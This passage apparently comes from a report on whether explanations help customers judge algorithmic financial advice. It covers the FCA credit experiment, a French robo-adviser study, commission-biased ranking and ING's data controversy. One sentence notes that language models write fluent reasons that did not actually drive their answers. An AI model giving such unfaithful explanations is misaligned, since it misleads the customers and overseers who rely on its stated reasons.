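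Other researchers have tested whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, gave 8,860 British adults five imaginary credit applications that an algorithm had accepted or rejected. Participants earned money for correctly judging whether each decision was right. One group saw an overview of the available data. Others saw which features mattered, a combination of the two, or the combination plus the exact rule:

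| | Data overview | Features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly, on average | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Spotted that the data were wrong | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted that the algorithm relied too much on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted that it ignored a relevant fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

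The fuller explanations made people more confident and worse at judging. Belton and colleagues suggest that when people are told a rule, they tend to check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. The student could make the same mistake by confirming that she meets the insurer's conditions without asking what they leave out. The experiment had no group without an explanation, and because it concerned credit decisions, its figures may not apply exactly to recommendations.

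Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, built a simplified robo-adviser for life insurance in France, where the law requires sellers to explain how a recommendation fits the client. Feature-based explanations did not improve people's understanding or help them follow only good advice. Explanations written like a conversation increased trust, sometimes to users' detriment.

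These results support giving customers explanations that help them find a reason to refuse. For the student, the most useful sentence might be "You don't need this policy if your parents' insurance covers your belongings."

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation can describe something other than what produced the recommendation. The French robo-adviser's chart was accurate because it came directly from the scoring formula, but it described the average customer with a given score, not the customer's own answers. In the lemonade game, the experimenters set the advice on most days to equal the demand that was about to occur, but the explanations referred to years of sales data. These invented explanations still made players more loyal and more willing to pay.

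Language models make this problem worse because they write fluent reasons whether or not those reasons affected the answer, as in heuristic collapse.

A reason can also be true but incomplete. Suppose an app scores two contents policies, adding a bonus for commission:

| | Fit with the student's needs | Commission bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

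Suppose an insurance app shows a customer policy A ahead of policy B and says it recommends A "because you rent". Renting is a reason to buy either policy, but the app lists A first because of the commission.

A firm can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites and running the recommender again. If the app still recommends contents insurance after the firm changes "rents" to "lives with parents", renting wasn't decisive. If the firm instead set the commissions equal, the app would rank policy B first.

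### What loses trust

Customers may object when a bank uses their payments to sell them things, even if the offers are useful. In 2014 the Dutch bank ING announced a trial of offers from other companies based on customers' payment data, then put it on hold after a public outcry. In 2019 it planned to use payment data to promote its own products, and the Dutch data protection authority wrote to the country's banks urging them to review such marketing. An offer of life insurance soon after a customer's first purchase in a baby shop may be well timed, but it also reveals that the bank has been watching what she buys. None of the experiments above varied how personal the data were, so it is unclear how much the use of personal data reduces customers' reliance on recommendations.

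Hidden payments give customers a good reason to trust a recommender less. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* argues that robo-advisers' conflicts of interest come from the economics of digital platforms rather than from commissions, and that clients usually can't see the scoring models. A customer who doesn't know about a conflict can't allow for it. If a payment raises the recommended share of stocks from an honest 55% to 70%, the customer who planned 40% and gives advice a weight of 0.5 ends up with 55% instead of 47.5%. Telling her about the payment may not solve this, since people in the disclosure experiments didn't discount biased advice enough.

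Customers also need a way to reach a person, particularly when something goes wrong. In *Building Trust in Financial Robo-Advisory and Overcoming Ethical Challenges*, Zarifis and Nunes recommend that people oversee the model, explain its advice and keep in regular contact with customers. The German experiment suggests that firms will gain from involving people, because customers follow advice more when a banker is involved. The same effect gives firms an incentive to attach a friendly name to the AI's advice without adding any human judgement. The bankers in that study did use their own judgement, and their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time. A firm could publish how often its own staff's recommendations differ from the AI's, and how long customers wait to speak to a member of staff.
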